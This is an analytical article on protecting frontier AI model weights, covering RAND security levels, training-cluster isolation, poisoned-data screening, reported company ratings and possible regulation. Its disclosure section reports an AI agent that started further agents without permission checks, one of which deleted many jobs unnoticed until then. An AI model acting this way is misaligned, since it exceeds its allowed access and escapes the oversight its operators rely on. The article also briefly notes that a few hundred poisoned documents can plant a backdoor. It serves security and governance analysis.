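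For a training cluster, SL5 requires every machine with network access to protected weights to be in a "Red Zone", an area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices and normally no windows. The servers that handle the weights also need shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, so that no more than a ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. This would make the electromagnetic attacks described earlier much harder.

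The rules for staff are just as strict. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. The developer repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

This could take a lot of staff time in a large run. Meta's figures for Llama 3 imply about eight unexpected interruptions a day. Not every interruption requires a visit to the servers, but whenever a technician without the top clearance has to replace a part, someone with that clearance would have to accompany them the whole time.

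SL5 also depends on chips that don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the rest of the server from reading their memory, whatever software the server is running. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, this protection depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

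The developer would then test a sample of the delivered accelerators, for instance by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Testing 50 of the 504 accelerators in a cluster like Lablup's would reveal a feature that fails on all of them. But if someone had altered only one chip, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including it.

Training data needs checks as well. All outside data would first go to a separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned or otherwise malicious content and people review what it flags. The largest K2-Horizon model processed about 15 trillion tokens in its main phase of training. If each document has 1,000 tokens and appears only once, and the software flags one in 10,000, people would have 1.5 million documents to review. At a minute each, this would take one person about 12 years of full-time work.

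A developer may review only a sample of the flagged documents and could easily miss a few hundred malicious ones. In research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 were enough to plant a backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they leave open whether even two consecutive encryption devices from different suppliers can protect a long-distance connection from a state.

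SL5 is therefore partly a research programme. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to this level within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the same group, gives the target as three to six months and predicts that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. OpenAI's security chief and several Anthropic employees contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

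The need to prepare early is most obvious for buildings. A 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, warned that dozens of new data centres might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Officials and data centre operators also told the researchers that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data centre. The researchers did not name the company, and the stolen intellectual property could have been something other than model weights.

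### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report and that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Other outlets repeated the rating less precisely. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, writes "at or below", which could also mean SL1 or SL2. Reuters' wording is narrower and probably closer to the original.

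Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers SL3 far too low to stop a country like China.

Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said that the security of its models is a priority and that it uses several layers of protection, some aided by AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Neither company disputed the rating in their reported replies.

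The assessors' identities and the controls they checked are not public. RAND had published its 262 controls little more than three months earlier, so any assessment done before then may have used only the rough outline from 2024. An assessor who finds 250 of 262 controls in place also has to decide whether the missing 12 matter. The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but the broader conclusion that neither company can reliably keep out a capable state is much better supported, because Rosen agrees with it under her own name and Anthropic has said much the same about itself.

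The report came two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A state that stole the right model might be able to use such discoveries. If the discoveries weaken the methods that protect an encrypted checkpoint's key, a thief could also copy the checkpoint now and decrypt it years later.

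### What developers disclose

Anthropic publishes more about its protections than most developers, but leaves out much of what an outsider would need to assess them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, covers the report's appendix on the security of weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections still don't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, or by states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. The company says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It can judge its own security well, but presumably knows much less about its competitors'.

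RAND's SL3 does include insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard completely and still fall short of SL3, which fits the reported rating.

The appendix lists ten controls. Some were already part of ASL-3 in 2025, such as limits on outgoing data and two-person approval. Others make stolen logins less useful. For example, highly privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. An attacker who copied an access token to their own computer outside Anthropic's network would probably be unable to use it.

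Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so readers can't tell whether a given control covers all training clusters or only some. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of exceptions would help an attacker.

The risk report also describes a failure on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and outdated instructions led it to start more agents without the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic had neither logged nor monitored these agents and noticed them only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

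Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters. As far as is known, the incident exposed no weights, but an intruder who had the same access and deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed for longer.

In another incident, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get an access key for several models, including the very capable Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights. The contractors could send the models questions only while the key worked. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

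Anthropic expects protection to become harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' capabilities may improve faster than defences. Tighter customer checks and measures against imitating a model also make stealing its weights more attractive, because they block easier ways to obtain its abilities.

Other developers are harder to compare because there seems to be no public RAND rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended protections roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do, but this doesn't show what the company has in place.

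There doesn't seem to be one for any Chinese developer either. Some of them, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models, so theft of those weights matters to them mainly before release. They still need to prevent tampering, because an altered model would reach everyone who downloads it.

### Why training is harder to isolate than serving

Rosen says that stronger protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access. These steps could slow the development of new models. OpenAI has already reported great cost and delay from much less drastic changes.

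Strict security is less of a burden for a finished model than for one still in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run models. Engineers would divide each facility into strictly separated parts and connect them with data diodes, hardware links that let data travel in only one direction. They would strip the most important components down to the functions they need and prove mathematically that they behave as specified.

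RAND considers this possible with existing technology, but the facilities would have few outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than for general use.

Fixed software suits a model in service because the same program can run for months. In training, researchers may want to change the code several times a day, and engineers have to repair it when a run fails. A mathematical proof applies only to the version engineers checked, so they have to redo at least some of the work each time the proven code changes.

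Limited connectivity also causes fewer problems for serving than for training. A serving facility receives the weights once and never has to send them out, and its answers need only about 2.8 Mbit/s for a million average users, by the earlier estimate. A training facility has to send out the complete weights at least once if another data centre will run the model, and more often if evaluation or reinforcement learning happens elsewhere.

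Pre-training could still take place in isolation, because it needs very little from outside once the developer has settled the code and dataset. At about four bytes per token, the largest K2-Horizon model's 15 trillion training tokens take up roughly 60 TB, which a one-way 10 Gbit/s link could transfer within 14 hours. The experiments before such a run and later reinforcement learning with tools that use the live internet are much harder to isolate. A developer could therefore start by isolating its longest pre-training runs, though it would still have to protect the weights after they leave the facility.

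### Which rules are binding?

Neither the SL3 framework nor the SL5 standard is legally binding. Some laws cover the security of model weights, but they are much less specific.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't list the controls that count as adequate. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Those who sign agree to name the attackers that their security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. These are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. A developer also has to plan for state attackers if it should expect them.

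California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes, and they can be fined if they don't follow their own published framework. The Act doesn't require a particular security level, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains a similar duty and doesn't require a particular security level either.

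NIST is preparing more detailed guidance, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which adapts SP 800-53 to different uses of AI. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, including one for AI developers, and hoped to complete them in 2027 if it had the resources. The outline goes into most detail on predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. Several of the controls NIST listed would also be useful in a training cluster, for example those on preventing data theft and recording where components came from.

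NIST assumed that organisations had already adopted its moderate set of controls, though it was willing to reconsider this. Thiergart and colleagues start from a much higher baseline, the US Defense Department's requirements for secret information. COSAiS is also optional, since each organisation applies the controls as needed. It could still matter if a government wrote it into contracts, as Wiley Rein expects will happen with NIST's guidance on data centres.

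### Should security standards be compulsory?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". One argument for requiring this is that a developer that isolates its cluster may fall behind a rival that doesn't. A law that applies to both removes much of this disadvantage, at least within one country.

There are precedents in other dangerous industries. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry groups had set them up because they believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security. For AI, Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches:

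| Approach | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based on the case studies and interviews rather than measurements. The first approach would need a new law and a regulator that could inspect data centres, test their defences and suspend a developer's operations. It would apply to every developer of high-risk models, while the others would cover only developers that choose to take part.

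Inspections would also let a regulator confirm a developer's security level without publishing details that would help an attacker. At present, the public has to rely on anonymous sources and on what companies choose to disclose.

The main objections to strict rules concern cost and feasibility. The rules could burden small companies and slow US developers while foreign competitors carry on as before, though a law could exempt companies whose models pose little risk. A fixed list of controls may also go out of date as attackers change their methods, leaving developers spending money on the wrong ones.

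A law also can't make a company do what nobody knows how to do. At SL5, a developer would need to detect poisoned data reliably and vet its staff to a standard that a private company may not be able to meet. Rosen therefore wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Under the fourth approach, the government could also open its testing and staff-vetting programmes to these companies without passing a law on security standards.

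These objections are much weaker for SL3. RAND expects that developers can introduce the SL3 controls within a year, and most of them don't depend on new inventions. A government could reasonably require SL3 of the largest developers now, while paying for the research that SL5 still needs. It would have to decide on SL5 buildings and chips first, because data centres that open in 2028 are already being planned.
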